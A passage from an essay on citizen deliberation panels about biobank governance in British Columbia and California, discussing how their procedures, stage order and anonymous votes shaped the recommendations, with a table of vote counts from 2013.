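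How much this helps depends on the procedure. Two people out of 25 can introduce a reason that nobody else had considered, but they can't win a vote on their own. If the panel had needed everyone's consent, these two could have blocked any recommendation. An organiser who chooses a diverse panel and then settles everything by majority vote may therefore give minorities a hearing but little power over the outcome.

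The 2007 panel began with its hopes and concerns about biobanks and then designed an imaginary one. *Evolutionary concepts in biobanking* reports that most members supported biobanks in principle and wanted adequate governance. *Informed consent in biobank research*, by Secko, Preto and colleagues, reports that members still disagreed about when researchers need consent for new studies. One recommendation was to protect donors' privacy without holding back research too much, which resembles saying that the town's building should serve everybody. Everyone who runs a biobank already knows that privacy and research can conflict, and Burgess and colleagues admit that the recommendation didn't say how to resolve that conflict.

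The order of the stages also caused trouble. Three small groups each reached its own recommendations, and the whole panel then tried to combine them in a final session. Members were frustrated at having to repeat arguments they had already finished, and they found that they had been using the same words to mean different things. The panel discussed only a small share of the issues.

In 2009, the organisers asked the small groups only to exchange views and left all attempts at agreement to the full panel. They also set five specific topics, such as how to approach donors and who should govern the samples. This time nobody complained about repetition, and the recommendations were more specific. Because the organisers changed the topics and the order together, it's unclear how much each change helped. A later panel in the province, on paying for cancer drugs, kept the new order. *Trade-offs,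 fairness, and funding for cancer drugs* explains that facilitators avoided early conclusions partly so that the small groups wouldn't form identities of their own. The town's residents already have such identities, so mixing the three groups at each table might work better.

Dry, Garrett and colleagues added anonymous votes to the process in California (*Community recommendations on biobank governance*, 2017). They contacted 162 people who had answered a state health survey, choosing them to vary in age, education and ethnicity. Of these, 51 completed four days of discussion in Los Angeles or San Francisco in 2013. Each evening, the research team turned the day's discussion into draft recommendations. On the last day, the members revised the wording, voted, and then explained their votes.

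The two panels voted on 57 recommendations. Of these, 23 had close matches in both cities and at least 80% support in each. The table shows some of the votes.

| Recommendation | City | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A community body should have a meaningful role in oversight | Los Angeles | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| A community body should have a meaningful role in oversight | San Francisco | 24 | 0 | 1 |
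| Misuse of samples or data should have consequences | San Francisco | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Donors should choose specifically how researchers use their samples | San Francisco | 10 | 11 | 4 |

The explanations showed differences of opinion that were not visible in the counts. On misuse, some of those who held back wanted harsher punishment for deliberate offences, while others disliked the emphasis on punishment. A negotiator who knew only the count might have softened the proposal and lost one side, or toughened it and lost the other. Holding an anonymous vote before the explanations also made it harder for confident speakers to sway others.

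The research team drafted the recommendations, which gave it some of the power that the council's chair has in the town, but the members could change the wording, which limited that power. The members also had a common starting point that the town lacks, because the organisers had already decided that the panels were about governing biobanks for medical research, and all the California participants had previously agreed to take part in health studies. People who objected to biobanks altogether were probably less likely to take part.

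The members also did not have to bargain. They gave advice, and no group of donors could close a biobank by refusing to sign. The panels are therefore good evidence that strangers can discuss a difficult subject and agree on many specific rules, but weak evidence about groups with vetoes and fixed purposes. In British Columbia, the organisation that commissioned advice in 2009 had promised to involve the public and changed its practices as a result. Elsewhere, the panels have mainly influenced method, and organisers in Minnesota and Western Australia have copied the 2007 design.

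Walmsley (2011), in *Stock options, tax credits or employment contracts please!*, complains that the designers of such panels tend to prize consensus and pay too little attention to persistent disagreement. The San Francisco vote on donors' control supports her complaint. Dry and colleagues report in detail only the recommendations with strong support, although they say the discussions of the contested ones were often long and complex. A biobank still has to decide how much control to give donors, and the people who write that rule could learn more from the arguments behind the 10 to 11 vote than from another unanimous call for oversight.
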